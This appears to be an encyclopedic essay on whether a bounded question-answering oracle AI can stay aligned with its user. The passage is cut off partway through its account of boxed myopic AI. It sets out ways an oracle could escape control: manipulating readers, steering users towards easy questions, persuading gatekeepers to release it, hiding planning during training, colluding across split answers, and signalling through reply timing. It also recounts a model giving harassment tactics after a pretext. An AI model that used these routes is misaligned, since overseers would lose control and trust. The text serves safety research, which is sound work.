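# Oracle AI: can a question-answering system with bounded computation be aligned with its user?

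## What an oracle AI is and what the feasibility claim says

An oracle AI is an artificial intelligence system meant to affect the world only through its answers to questions. Suppose an engineer asks one how to build a better battery. The system computes for a while and returns text that lists materials, gives a procedure for making the cell, and perhaps estimates how many years it will last. It does not order chemicals or run a factory. The engineer judges the answer and decides whether to build anything.

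The idea comes from AI safety research, where it appeals because people might benefit from a very capable system without letting it act. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name, according to *Oracle AI*, an entry in the online forum LessWrong's wiki. A commenter on *Oracle*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, points out that the word already had another meaning in computer science. In complexity theory, an oracle is an imaginary black box that instantly solves a problem, even one that no computer could solve. Unlike that black box, an oracle AI runs on finite hardware and can be wrong.

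The feasibility claim is that such a system, running on limited computation, could serve its user faithfully at some level of sophistication and be widely useful at that level without improving itself. The claim depends heavily on how its terms are defined.

### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* sorts advanced AI systems into "castes", which Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 15* (2014) summarises for an online reading group. An oracle does nothing but answer questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own in the world, in pursuit of aims that may be open-ended and long-range. Told to produce a better battery, a genie would buy the materials, arrange the manufacture, deliver the battery and stop. A sovereign with a mandate to improve the world's energy supply might decide for itself that batteries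 were the thing to work on, and it would carry on afterwards without further orders. (Tool AI, Holden Karnofsky's 2012 term for a system that computes and displays answers without acting on them, is a close relative of the oracle.)

Weak genies already exist. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) describes an AI agent that got someone into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations. An oracle might have come up with the same plan, but a person would have had to read it and carry it out, and most people would have balked. That human step is the main protection an oracle offers, and its strength depends on how well the person understands the answer. It is easy to see what is wrong with the gym plan, but a reader could miss a harmful step in a two-hundred-page manufacturing procedure.

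The castes overlap. Arbital classes oracles as a subtype of genie that accepts only orders to answer a question. Grace's summary adds that each caste can more or less emulate the others: an oracle can explain step by step how to get a command carried out, and a genie that receives only questions behaves as an oracle. The castes therefore differ mainly in how people might keep control of them, and not much in what they ultimately make possible. Their ranking by safety is also less obvious than it looks, partly because a working oracle gives its owner a great deal of power.

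The word "oracle" also doesn't specify how capable the system is. A pocket calculator is a superhuman oracle for arithmetic. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) considers oracles for mathematics, which would fall somewhere between a calculator and a system that can take any question, and cautions that even oracles limited to one domain can pose safety risks. The feasibility claim refers to "some level of sophistication", and at the level of a calculator it is plainly true but not very interesting. The dispute is about how sophisticated an oracle can be while the claim stays true, and whether that is sophisticated enough for the battery.

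### What bounded computation means

"Bounded computation" can refer to at least five limits, and a system may have any of them without the others.

The most familiar bound is a limit on time per question, such as stopping the battery calculation after an hour. A time limit means little unless someone also specifies the hardware, because an hour in a data centre allows far more calculation than an hour on a laptop. A limit on memory restricts how much the system can hold while it works, and so how many candidate designs it can compare at once. A system with little memory but no time limit could still run for months.

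A reset after each answer erases whatever the system stored while working, so if a user asks about electrodes on Monday and electrolytes on Tuesday, the system has no record of the first question when it answers the second. The weights of a neural network are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns a question into an answer. If they stay fixed, the system has the same learned skill at its thousandth question as at its first, though it can still use new material that the user includes in the question. A chatbot with fixed weights may still keep notes on its user for a year, which a reset after each answer would prevent.

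The last limit is that the system cannot acquire hardware. It cannot rent servers, copy itself to other machines or raise its own quotas. This limit depends on people as well as software, because an oracle could truthfully answer that it would do better on the battery with more processors, and the engineer could then install them.

The core of the feasibility claim is a fixed cap on the time, memory or processing that a system may spend on a question, which the system cannot raise. A designer may add resets and fixed weights as precautions. None of these limits restricts the computation used to train the system, which may have been enormous, so a bounded system need not be weak.

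A limit on the length of answers restricts what reaches the user, but not the computation behind it. If an operator allows only "yes" or "no", the system could still spend a month on the battery question.

### Alignment with one user

An oracle is aligned with its user if it honestly gives the answers the user is asking for and does not steer the user towards other ends. An aligned oracle would give the engineer a design she could make and state the design's weak points, without subtly steering her towards a particular supplier or towards asking it more questions.

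Alignment with one user is a weaker requirement than alignment with humanity. A system aligned with humanity would have to weigh the interests of people who never asked it anything, such as lithium miners or people living near a factory, and its builders would have to decide whose values count when those interests clash. Alignment with one user, which is roughly the standard a good consultant meets, leaves all of that to the user and the laws she lives under.

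Some writers doubt that the lower standard is enough. *Oracle AI* summarises a taxonomy by Luke Muehlhauser, based on a draft by Daniel Dewey, in which an oracle with goals of its own counts as safe only if those goals are fully compatible with human goals. Building such an oracle would then require a full specification of human values, and anyone who had that could build a benevolent agent instead. The argument assumes that the oracle has goals and is intelligent enough to deeply affect the world through text alone. It is much weaker when applied to a system that knows a lot of chemistry and little else.

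The lower standard certainly leaves room for misuse. As Stuart Armstrong notes in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, owners could use an oracle for selfish or destructive ends, and a perfectly faithful oracle would help them. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) examined whether cleverer answers could prevent this by helping people with good intentions while being useless to everyone else. They began with a small demonstration in which the model Claude Opus 5.5 refused a request for ways to make a coworker unhappy. It listed such tactics, with examples, when the person asking claimed to be the likely victim and said they wanted to prepare.

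The formal model is a zero-sum game between a defender and an attacker, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The defender chooses a row of a payoff matrix *A* and the attacker chooses a column, and both may randomise. If the defender uses probabilities *p* and the attacker uses *q*, the defender's expected payoff is *p*ᵀ*Aq*. Her best plan is the *p* that maximises the payoff she is guaranteed whatever the attacker does, and his is the *q* that minimises the most she can get. Both know the matrix but may lack the computing power to find these plans. An AI without this limitation publishes advice that both can read.

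The defender's best plan reveals the attacker's. Once he knows her plan, he can see which of his options do best against it. In almost all such games, his own best plan mixes exactly those options, in proportions he can find by solving a set of linear equations. Complexity theorists believe this is an easier kind of problem than solving the game from scratch. Mattsson and colleagues therefore proved that if the attacker can compute at least as much as the defender and can solve such equations, no public advice can let her find her best plan in every game while keeping him from finding his in even one. The proof doesn't rely on the AI's unlimited computing power, so a bounded oracle that managed to give such advice would face the same conflict.

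A second model, about information, quantifies the loss. A treasure lies in one of two places, each equally likely, and two players, a defender and an attacker, each search one place. A player who finds it alone gets 1, and if both find it they split it. With no advice, each expects 1/2. If the AI tells only the defender where to look, she expects 3/4. If it tells both, she expects 1/2, the same as with no advice. Withholding some advice sometimes helps the defender. In another game there are four possible situations, two in which only the defender's choice matters and two in which only the attacker's does. An AI that gives advice only in the defender's two situations raises her expected payoff from 1/2 to 3/4, while full disclosure leaves it at 1/2.

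The theorem covers only a single round of pure conflict in which the AI gives the defender the greatest possible help, so it may not apply to an AI that settles for giving somewhat less. But the AI in the model is trying to favour the defender. An oracle aligned with whoever is asking doesn't try to do this, so protection against misuse has to come from something other than user alignment. The options Mattsson and colleagues discuss include vetting users before they get access, which AI companies already do with some of their newest models, and encrypting advice so that only the intended reader can use it.

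### Instrumental goals and self-improvement

An instrumental goal is something a system seeks because it helps with almost any other aim. For an oracle, the standard example is computing power. A system that aims to give the most accurate answer possible could do better with more processors, whether the question is about batteries, bridges or birds. *Oracle AI* takes this reasoning to its extreme, in which the oracle converts all the matter outside its box into computing hardware and kills everyone in the process. How much computing power a system could use depends heavily on the scope of its aim. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* distinguishes orders that a system can complete with bounded effort from goals that more effort always fulfils a little further. "Find a design that stores a fifth more energy than this one" is a bounded order, while "Find the best possible battery" is an open-ended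 goal. A system with the open-ended goal would have a use for every processor it could get, even under a tight cap on its computation.

Recursive self-improvement means that an AI system improves its own design, and that each version is better than the last at making the next. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2026) disputes the standard account, in which self-improvement is an instrumental goal. On that account, greater capability helps with almost any aim, so an AI able to improve itself would keep doing so until nobody could control it. Progress can also compound without any system rewriting itself. In a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler described AI research as a set of tasks that many separate AI services could gradually automate, and contrasted this with self-improvement inside a single opaque agent. The feasibility claim rules out only an oracle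 redesigning itself, so an engineer could still ask an oracle with fixed weights how to design its successor.

### The 2012 analysis

The best-known treatment of these issues is *Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, in the peer-reviewed journal *Minds and Machines*. They assumed an oracle of human-level intelligence or better, in physical confinement, whose operators can reset it. They examined methods of controlling such a system and criticised each one. Their discussion covers physical security, the difficulty of programming an AI to do nothing except answer, and the psychological weaknesses that an oracle could exploit in the people who talk to it.

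One of their requirements, that the oracle's answers be accurate only to the best of its current ability, bears directly on computing power. Suppose that with its present data and hardware the oracle can estimate the battery's life at eight years, give or take three. If its goal is accuracy without qualification, the three-year margin is a shortcoming, and acquiring more processors to shrink it is part of the task. If the goal is accuracy to the best of its current ability, the same estimate fully succeeds and the oracle has no need for more processors. The drawback is that an oracle can satisfy the requirement and still be mistaken. A designer also has to define "current" as the moment the question arrives, because otherwise a system that gained hardware while working on the answer would have to meet the standard of its new, higher ability.

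They conclude cautiously that an oracle "might be safer than unrestricted AI, but still remains potentially dangerous". (The LessWrong entry has "probably" safer, which is a little stronger than the abstract.) This conclusion rests on conceptual analysis, since in 2012 nobody had a system of the assumed kind to test. It also applies to oracles at or above human level, so it has limited bearing on a less capable oracle that might still answer questions about batteries well.

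### Four questions

The feasibility claim combines four questions, and evidence on one of them may have no bearing on the others.

1. Can anyone build such a system? It has to answer hard questions while its answers remain its only intended effect on the world, and the caps on its computation have to hold.
2. Will its answers serve the user? A system can respect every limit on its hardware and still flatter, mislead or manipulate the person reading.
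3. Is it useful at a level where it is safe? The calculator is safe and the superhuman oracle might solve the battery problem outright, but the claim needs a single level at which an oracle is both safe and widely useful.
4. Can it do without self-improvement? An oracle that never changes might be good enough for most purposes, or people might soon abandon it for systems that keep getting better.

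## Arguments about whether answering questions requires goals

An oracle with no goals would have no reason to mislead the engineer about her battery and no use for extra processors. Newcomers to the idea often assume that any question-answering system would lack goals, because answering a question feels different from pursuing a goal. Researchers have argued about this assumption since at least 2008, mostly in essays and forum posts and with almost no experiments.

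### The argument from search

In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on the risks of advanced AI, rejected the assumption that answering questions doesn't require goals. If someone asks you the time and you say "7:30", you don't notice yourself pursuing a goal. Yet you wanted to answer, looked at a watch you had bought, and turned your head with a skill you learned as an infant. Yudkowsky argued that because all of this stays in the background, people imagine that question-answering can be separated from the machinery that produces it.

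His argument has four steps:

1. Good answers are rare among possible answers. Almost no string of text describes a battery, and very few of the batteries described would work.
2. Something has to pick out the good answers, and hitting so small a target takes a very powerful search.
3. The search can't examine everything, so the system has to choose what to think about and what to learn.
4. Those choices serve the goal of answering, which therefore gives rise to subgoals: finding efficient ways to solve problems, acquiring information and improving its own code.

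LessWrong's *Oracle AI* entry adds computing power to the subgoals, which Yudkowsky's post never quite spells out.

The first three steps are hard to dispute. The fourth is weaker because "subgoal" covers both choices that affect only the computation, such as examining lithium compounds before sodium ones, and actions that affect the outside world, such as acquiring new laboratory data.

Yudkowsky also considered an obvious fix, giving the system the goal of having no effect on the world except through its answers. But any computation has physical effects. A spinning hard drive moves nearby objects by minute distances, and in a chaotic system such as the weather, small disturbances grow. If every outside effect carries an infinite penalty, every option is infinitely bad, and the system has no basis for choosing between them. A designer would have to specify which effects count, and that depends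 on what people care about. Yudkowsky concluded that specifying an oracle was a big problem in its own right, though he didn't conclude that an oracle was impossible.

Yudkowsky also argued that an oracle could correctly answer the question "What is the code of an AI that always does the right thing?" only if it already contained a full account of what is right. Its builders would then have solved the problem that the oracle was supposed to let them avoid, which is how to make an AI that shares human values, or what Yudkowsky calls a Friendly AI.

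This argument is persuasive about an oracle that can answer the question, but it doesn't apply to one that replies "I don't know", and even an oracle that is excellent at batteries could give that reply. The battery question does depend partly on the engineer's values, since a cell that stores a fifth more energy but is far too expensive would meet her request as worded and be useless to her. But she can add a price limit and ask again. The oracle needs to know more of her values to answer more open questions well.

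### Karnofsky's tool and Yudkowsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute in 2012 for ignoring a simpler possibility, which he illustrated with Google Maps. The software considers possible routes, scores each on factors such as distance and traffic, and displays the best. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it, and the software has nothing to gain by tricking her. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012) reproduces this part of his critique.

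Karnofsky described a tool AI as a program with two steps. It calculates which action *A* would maximise some parameter, given a fixed data set. It then displays *A*, along with the likely intermediate outcomes and other actions that score well. An agent has the same first step, but its second step is to carry out *A*. If programmers can separate the steps, they can write the second one either way. Neither of the tool's steps is an instruction to maximise anything, so he considers it a category error to say the tool wants something.

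This challenges the fourth step of the argument from search. A tool that would do better with more data doesn't collect them, because *D* is fixed. It can display a recommendation to collect them, with its reasons. Karnofsky treated self-improvement similarly, suggesting that people could put a tool through a process that stops after a set number of rounds and yields a new tool.

Yudkowsky replied later in 2012. He called Karnofsky's tool a planning oracle and allowed that it might turn out to be the best design, but he objected that the plain-English description hid most of the difficulty. In a 2011 exchange with the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn, Karnofsky had sketched a program that loops through every possible action and predicts its outcome. Even map software has too many routes to check this way, so it uses shortcuts. On harder problems, the shortcuts largely determine which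 answers the system finds.

Yudkowsky used the Rubik's Cube as an example. Researchers took about 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and about 15 more to produce a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. They had to invent new methods and write new code. An oracle that outdid people on problems like this would have to do similar original research, so it would be much less transparent than a route planner.

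Yudkowsky also saw a problem in how an oracle displays its answers. If you ask the chess computer Deep Blue why you should move a pawn, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions. A designer might instead require answers that people can understand, and score the system by how the user responds. Yudkowsky borrowed an example of how this could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system tells him he will certainly die soon, and he kills himself in despair, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. The example is contrived, but it shows the mistake of letting the system score its answer by what happens after someone reads it.

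*Tools versus agents* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, develops this objection. The best plan for a large goal would probably look like a long list of emails to send and commands to type, so people would depend on the system's summary to know what the plan would do. If the system judges a summary by whether people in the future would agree that it was good, a plan that rewires people's minds until they agree scores very well. Armstrong also noticed that a tool's plans fail if people stop carrying them out. An agent could carry out a plan to murder people one by one, but people following it would stop after the first few deaths, so a tool would rank it low. It would give high ranks to plans that people won't want to stop or won't be able to stop.

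He added that a plan usually works better if a very intelligent system oversees it, so the top plans would tend to bring people back to the tool for more advice. "The AI may have no preferences, but its plans will have preferences," he wrote. One commenter objected that Karnofsky had in mind something more transparent and much less powerful. That seems right. Karnofsky's tool would be transparent in the way a route on a map is, because a person can read it and see where it goes, so the two men seem to have been partly arguing about different machines.

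Karnofsky replied to Yudkowsky that programmers routinely build interfaces that let people understand software that doesn't work the way people think. Yudkowsky pointed to the winning entry in Netflix's million-dollar contest to predict film ratings, which blended 107 algorithms. Explaining one of its recommendations would be far harder than explaining a route.

### Armstrong's easier target

Armstrong had doubts about tools, but he thought that a safe oracle, even one with goals, would be easier to build than a safe AI that acts on its own. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* gives the example of libertarians, communists, religious groups and environmentalists. To build an autonomous AI that it considered safe, each group would have to put most of its own values into the machine. But they would all consider an oracle safe if it stayed in its box and answered accurately.

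Armstrong uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given description, to compare the difficulty of building an oracle with that of building a safe general AI. A group's values take a long description, which the oracle's designers can leave out. He therefore estimates that the safe general AI is many orders of magnitude harder to build, though he warns against taking the figure too literally.

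Readers of a forum version, *Why safe Oracle AI is easier than safe general AI* (2011), replied that "obey my commands" is just as short and easy to agree on, but a machine that obeyed commands literally would be dangerous. Another reader imagined asking an oracle how to prevent the most future human deaths and receiving a gene sequence to insert into people's DNA. The answer might be accurate even if the gene worked by ending human reproduction. Armstrong agreed that "accurately" was hard to define and suggested that "informatively mostly accurate" was closer to what he meant.

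These objections weaken the estimate of how hard it is to build a safe oracle more than they weaken the claim that an oracle is easier than an autonomous AI. An autonomous AI also needs accurate beliefs, and it needs values as well. But a safe oracle could be much easier to build than a safe autonomous AI and still be too hard for anyone to build.

### Three things called an oracle

Part of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "oracle". *Oracle AI* summarises Muehlhauser's taxonomy, which includes oracles with goals and three kinds of system without them. An adviser gathers data and works out what people ought to do. A question-answerer responds to a particular question. A predictor takes a body of data and produces a probability distribution over further data.

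The engineer could ask an adviser what her company should do about energy storage. She could ask a question-answerer for a cell that stores a fifth more energy than this one and costs no more. She could also give a predictor ten thousand test records and have it forecast the next reading from a cell on her bench.

Yudkowsky's claim about values applies to advisers, since nobody can say what a company ought to do without some view of what matters. The taxonomy reaches the same conclusion. Google Maps is a question-answerer whose user has already supplied the aim, a quick route. According to the taxonomy, question-answerers can be hard to tell apart from advisers. A system that answers "What is the best battery?" is giving advice if it has to interpret "best" itself. Predictors need no aim from the user, but the taxonomy lists two dangers: they may show goal-seeking behaviour, and their predictions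 may influence people.

The taxonomy also makes it true by definition that every AI oracle has goals, because it doesn't count a system without goals, such as Google Maps, as an AI. A 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro similarly defines an AI as a system with goals that it tries to accomplish by acting in the world, and Karnofsky complained about that definition. Such definitions don't settle whether a particular question-answering system will mislead its user.

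### From searching to wanting

A little notation helps to show where the argument from search needs an extra premise. Let *a* be a possible answer, and suppose the system returns the answer with the highest score *S*(*a*) among those it examines. Here are two ways to define the score:

- *S*(*a*) = the probability that *a* is correct, given the data.
- *S*(*a*) = Σ P(*w* | the user reads *a*) × *V*(*w*), where *w* ranges over possible futures and *V*(*w*) is the value the system places on each.

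Both scores may require a very powerful search, but only the second compares futures and so gives the system something like a desire about the world. A system with the first score could examine a trillion battery designs without calculating how the engineer would react to any of them.

Commenters on *Tools versus agents* drew a similar distinction using the example of a bridge. One AI could report the plans that would produce a sturdy bridge if someone built them. Another could choose which plans to list so that people who read the list would probably build a sturdy bridge. The second AI would leave out an excellent design if it might alarm the builders. One commenter thought the first kind of AI would be harder to specify, because the consequences of giving an answer are such a natural measure of its quality.

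An oracle's incentives depend on how far ahead it looks as well as on how its answers are scored. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023) calls an oracle myopic if it considers only the outcome of the prediction it is making, and non-myopic if it also considers its other predictions. Suppose that an honest answer about the battery, like every later answer, has a 90% chance of being correct. A worse answer has only a 70% chance, but it steers the engineer towards easy questions, which the oracle gets right 99% of the time. A myopic oracle gives the honest answer. An oracle that also counts *n* later answers expects 0.9 + 0.9*n* correct answers if it is honest and 0.7 + 0.99*n* if it steers her, so it does better by steering her when *n* is at least 3. The essayist Gwern lists this sort of manipulation among the problems with oracles in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*.

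Powerful search doesn't by itself give a system goals about the world. The argument also requires the premise that designers or training will give the system a score that depends on the effects of its answers.

### What a limit on computation blocks

A fixed cap on computation helps with one part of this problem but doesn't remove other tendencies. If the system can spend only a set number of operations on the battery question, more processors can't improve its answer, so it has no reason to seek them for that purpose.

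| What the search might favour | Does a cap on this question block it? |
|---|---|
| Running longer on this question | Yes |
| Getting more hardware for this question | Yes, if the cap counts operations; a time limit alone doesn't |
| Choosing which ideas to examine first | No; a smaller budget makes the choice more important |
| Giving the user a program to run on another machine | No |
| Wording the answer to change what the user does | No |
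| Steering the user towards easier questions later | No |

The program is an awkward case because it runs outside the oracle. The engineer might receive a few hundred lines of code and a suggestion to run them for a month in a data centre. If she did, the program would carry out a much larger search than the oracle's cap allows, even though the oracle itself had stayed within the cap.

Influencing people can also take little computation. Armstrong describes an informal experiment in which Yudkowsky played an AI confined to a box and other people played its gatekeepers. Each gatekeeper would earn $10 for refusing to let him out, and he persuaded three of the five to release him. Five games are weak evidence, but Yudkowsky had only a human brain to work with. A computation limit low enough to prevent persuasion that effective might also prevent useful work on batteries.

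A cap on computation therefore addresses the system's incentive to acquire more resources for answering the current question. Protection against answers that steer readers has to come from how the answers are scored, or from limits on what the system knows about its readers.

### An oracle with no model of itself

The AI researcher Steven Byrnes proposed a limit of this second kind in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019). His oracle would learn to predict missing pieces of a huge body of data, such as everything on the internet. Its model of the world would contain people, companies and computers, but nothing marked as "me". It might learn from the news that a supercomputer in Mexico was running an AI project without concluding that it was that project.

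A system with no idea that it exists wouldn't recognise a question as addressed to it, so users would query its model of the world indirectly. To find a cure for cancer, they would have ordinary software search the model for the least improbable scenario in which someone discovers a cure within ten years. The output might describe a scientist who combines two therapies, and doctors would then try the combination. Byrnes argued that such a system can't try to preserve itself or plan to manipulate its readers.

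Byrnes argued that after one success, newspapers would widely cover the oracle, and it would start to model the machine in Mexico as it models anything else. Asked about Alzheimer's disease, it might predict that the scientists in Mexico will get the cure from their oracle, so it would have to predict its own answer. Byrnes suggested asking instead for a scenario in which a group with no access to any AI oracle finds the cure. A scenario could also omit something important, such as the treatment starting a plague, so users would need to ask follow-up questions about the treatment's effects.

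The weak point of the proposal for a self-unaware oracle is how to build one. Byrnes first wrote that any system that takes an input, runs a fixed calculation and returns an output would be unaware of itself, but he later withdrew the claim. He also withdrew an example based on Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that predicts data by considering every program that might have generated them. The method selects a predictive program, and that program might have a model of itself. A commenter agreed that a self-unaware oracle would probably avoid the problems of agency, but thought that nobody knew how to ensure self-unawareness. A system that affects the world predicts it better if it knows about its own effects.

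Another commenter offered evolution as a counterexample. Evolution has no model of itself, yet it has filled the Earth with things that evolve and has become more efficient along the way. This is a fair reason not to treat self-ignorance as a complete solution, but evolution works by repeatedly copying things in the world, which an oracle that answers a question and stops doesn't do.

### Whether training for prediction selects a planner

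Byrnes hoped that training on prediction would produce a system that only predicts. Lauro Langosco argued in 2022 that such training might produce a planner instead. He began with a system that tries to predict the input from a camera as accurately as possible. It would predict most accurately by seizing the camera and feeding it a blank image forever. The natural fix is to train on recorded data and never act on the system's outputs during training, so that it can't gain anything by interfering.

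Langosco doubted that this would be enough. A very general predictor makes thousands of small choices, such as which inputs to attend to and when to stop thinking. Training shapes these choices to improve its predictions. If the system later discovers that influencing people or obtaining hardware would also improve its predictions, the natural extension of its habits is to do those things too. He didn't think this had to happen, and he wasn't certain that it would.

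A critic replied with an argument about training. Gradient descent, the usual method, repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors on the training data. A network that had begun to plan would sometimes make a less accurate prediction now to make later ones easier. This never works on recorded data, because the network's outputs cannot change what comes next. Training would therefore weaken the planning long before it became skilful.

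Langosco replied that a planner too weak to see its opportunities would behave just like an honest predictor, and that a strong one would detect when it was in training and hide its planning. Training would then not favor the honest system over the planner. The critic pointed out that many strange systems match an honest predictor on the training data, including one that predicts perfectly in training and crashes as soon as anyone uses it, so Langosco needed some reason to expect a planner in particular.

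He argued that planning is a general skill and that hard prediction problems reward general skills. That makes a planner more likely than a model that crashes, but it leaves open whether the planning is only about the computation, as in the choice between lithium and sodium, or also about the people who read the answers. Training on recorded data helps because it removes any reward for influencing the world during training, but it doesn't determine what the system will do once its answers have effects. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes an oracle that doesn't consider any effects of its predictions as ideal for safety but unlikely. A cap on computation does little here because it doesn't apply to training.

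### A level that is both safe and useful

An oracle may be safe only while it is too weak to matter. Arbital expresses this view in discussing an oracle for set theory. It says people might be able to build a system that safely reports whether a theorem has a proof, "but we can’t see how to use that capability to save the world". The reasoning is that an answer that can do a lot of good can usually also do a lot of harm, so restricting answers reduces both.

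The best case on the other side also comes from mathematics. A commenter on *Tools versus agents* proposed an oracle that receives some axioms and a statement, and has to prove or disprove the statement as fast as it can. Its score is 1/*T*, where *T* is the number of cycles it takes on a virtual computer. It can write and run any programs on that computer, and it returns to its initial state after each problem. This system has an explicit goal and could be an extremely powerful searcher. But the goal concerns only what happens on the virtual computer, and the system has no information about people. The axioms would be the same in countless different worlds, so they give it almost no evidence about who is reading its output. Its users also don't have to trust it, because a simple program can check a formal proof line by line.

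Another commenter replied that such a system would be useful but wouldn't change the world. This second commenter said that people would have to add physics to make it good at engineering, and tell it about the Earth and human beings to make it good at most other things, at which point it could become dangerous. The first commenter thought that mathematics alone could be immensely useful. The exchange suggests that an oracle's safety depends on what it knows about as well as how intelligent it is. An oracle that answers questions about batteries needs to know chemistry, physics and some prices, but very little of the psychology it would need to advise on a divorce or an election.

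The two sides also set different standards for usefulness. In this debate, saving the world usually means preventing a catastrophe that someone else's AI would cause. An oracle that couldn't do that could still be widely useful, as map software is. The feasibility claim requires only that lower standard, so Arbital's sentence isn't an argument against it.

Some questions outside mathematics have answers that people can check. Armstrong suggests asking an oracle only questions that people could solve themselves given enough time, then thoroughly testing a random selection of its answers. The testers must choose which answers to test after the oracle has given them, so that the oracle can't behave well only on the tests. If all of a thousand randomly chosen answers are correct, the testers can be 95% confident that the error rate among the rest is below about 0.3%. That still allows for nearly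 300 bad answers out of 100,000, and a hostile system would need only one bad answer to an important question to cause harm.

Checking also takes longer for some properties than for others. The engineer can build the cell and measure its capacity within weeks. She can't confirm an eight-year life without waiting or relying on accelerated tests, and she might sell a million cells before learning that one in a million catches fire. She could reasonably use an oracle for questions about capacity long before she trusted it with questions about lifespan or fire risk.

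In the discussion of *Why safe Oracle AI is easier than safe general AI*, one participant hoped that even an oracle limited to easier or fully specified questions could help people design a safe general AI. A critic thought such an oracle would be a huge step towards an unsafe one. *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* (Byrnes, 2019) argues that stopping at oracles would leave a technical barrier between the systems people use and the dangerous ones. Gwern expects economic pressure to push people towards agents anyway.

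## Formal results on limiting time, memory and output

Informal arguments about an oracle's goals rely on guesses about what training will produce. In a formal model, researchers instead specify the system's goal and work out what a limit on its time, memory or answers achieves. But their proofs cover only systems that satisfy the model's assumptions.

### Time limits and resets

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom considered time limits and resets in their 2012 analysis. A time limit can apply to the computation or to the reward. A limit on computation stops the system after, say, an hour. It doesn't restrict the purpose of the answer, because in that hour the system could write a battery procedure whose harmful effects appear ten years later. With a limit on reward, only what happens within the hour counts towards the system's score. A system that maximises this score gains nothing from processors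 that arrive next month or from an engineer who returns tomorrow with easier questions.

A reset stops the system from building up a profile of the engineer or resuming a plan, but it doesn't change the system's motives. The engineer can accidentally undo this protection by pasting Monday's answer into Tuesday's question, because the oracle then receives everything in that answer, including any message meant for its later self.

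A system with a short horizon can still pursue long-term aims if, as in some designs, later rewards get less weight instead of being cut off. If each day of delay halves a reward's weight, a reward thirty days away counts for about a billionth as much as the same reward today, but ten billion units of it would still outweigh one unit today. A strict cutoff avoids this by giving no weight to rewards that come after it.

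The problem Langosco raised about hidden planners is harder. A system with long-term plans could give the same answers as one that optimises only for the current question, so scoring one question at a time may not distinguish them. The models of oracles described next set this problem aside by assuming that the system maximises its reward for a single episode, the period over which reward counts.

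### A short list of permitted answers

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assumed the worst about an oracle's abilities and motives. Their oracle chooses one output from a set that includes *e*, a message that would eventually lead people to release the oracle. Release brings the largest possible reward, so an intelligent oracle chooses *e*. They proposed two remedies. The counterfactual oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer. The low-bandwidth oracle has to choose from a list *L* of *m* permitted answers, so however intelligent it is, it can't send *e* unless *e* is on the list.

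A choice among *m* answers carries log₂(*m*) bits of information, so a yes or no carries 1 bit and a choice among 32 answers carries 5. A 2,000-character page of plain text takes up about 16,000 bits. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and permitting only shorter ones. With a 5-bit limit, the engineer could list 32 battery designs and ask which will last longest. The answer might be very useful, but she has to come up with the designs herself.

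Short answers can still express subtle judgements. Suppose the oracle picks which of *m* companies will have the best-performing shares over the next week. Its reward is (*m* − *r*)/(*m* − 1), where *r* is the chosen company's actual rank. With 32 companies, the best pick earns 1, the worst earns 0 and the ninth best earns about 0.74. For a question with no such ranking, such as which research project to fund, people could fund both the oracle's choice and a randomly chosen project, and base the reward on how much better the oracle's choice turned out.

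The operator has to settle the reward for each answer within one episode, because an oracle that also optimized for later rewards could split a dangerous message across several answers that each look harmless.

Using several oracles can recreate this problem. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, people are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so an answer takes 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. If they can check the first half by itself, they can reward the first oracle and shut it down before starting the second, and Armstrong and O'Rourke see no problem with this. If they can check only the complete answer, neither oracle's reward has been settled when the oracles choose their outputs, and they could collude.

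Two messages that are each safe can be dangerous together. The safety check covered the 32 messages in *L*, but the combined answer is one of the 1,024 pairs in *L* × *L*. Suppose the engineer wants a two-ingredient cleaner for battery casings, and each oracle names one ingredient from a list of 32 household products. Someone who inspected the products one at a time could approve both bleach and ammonia, which release toxic gas when mixed. Settling the rewards one after the other removes the oracles' motive to collude, but the pairs still need their own safety check.

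The timing of a reply can also carry information. If an oracle with 32 permitted answers can choose which of 64 minutes to reply in, its choice of minute adds 6 bits to the 5 in its answer. The operator can prevent this by releasing every answer at a fixed time.

Restricting an oracle to a short list of permitted answers gives an unusually strong safety guarantee, because it holds whatever the oracle's goals are. But someone must know that every answer on the list is safe, and if the list is short enough to check, people still have to do most of the inventing.

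### Boxed myopic AI

Another approach is to allow longer answers and try to remove the system's motive for escape. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter designed a system they call boxed myopic AI in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). They expanded the analysis in a journal article, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021).

The computer sits in a sealed room with a human operator and has no connection to the outside. At each step, it displays text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode lasts a fixed number of steps. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step earns 0.

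The system sometimes hands a whole episode to a human mentor, who chooses the messages while the system learns. It does this more often when it expects to learn more. Because it starts with a finite amount to learn, it relies on the mentor less and less. Cohen and colleagues proved that in the long run the system earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

The safety argument has four steps:

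1. The system chooses its messages only to maximise the current episode's reward.
2. It can't affect the outside world until the door opens, which ends the episode.
3. By then, the operator has already given all the rewards for the episode.
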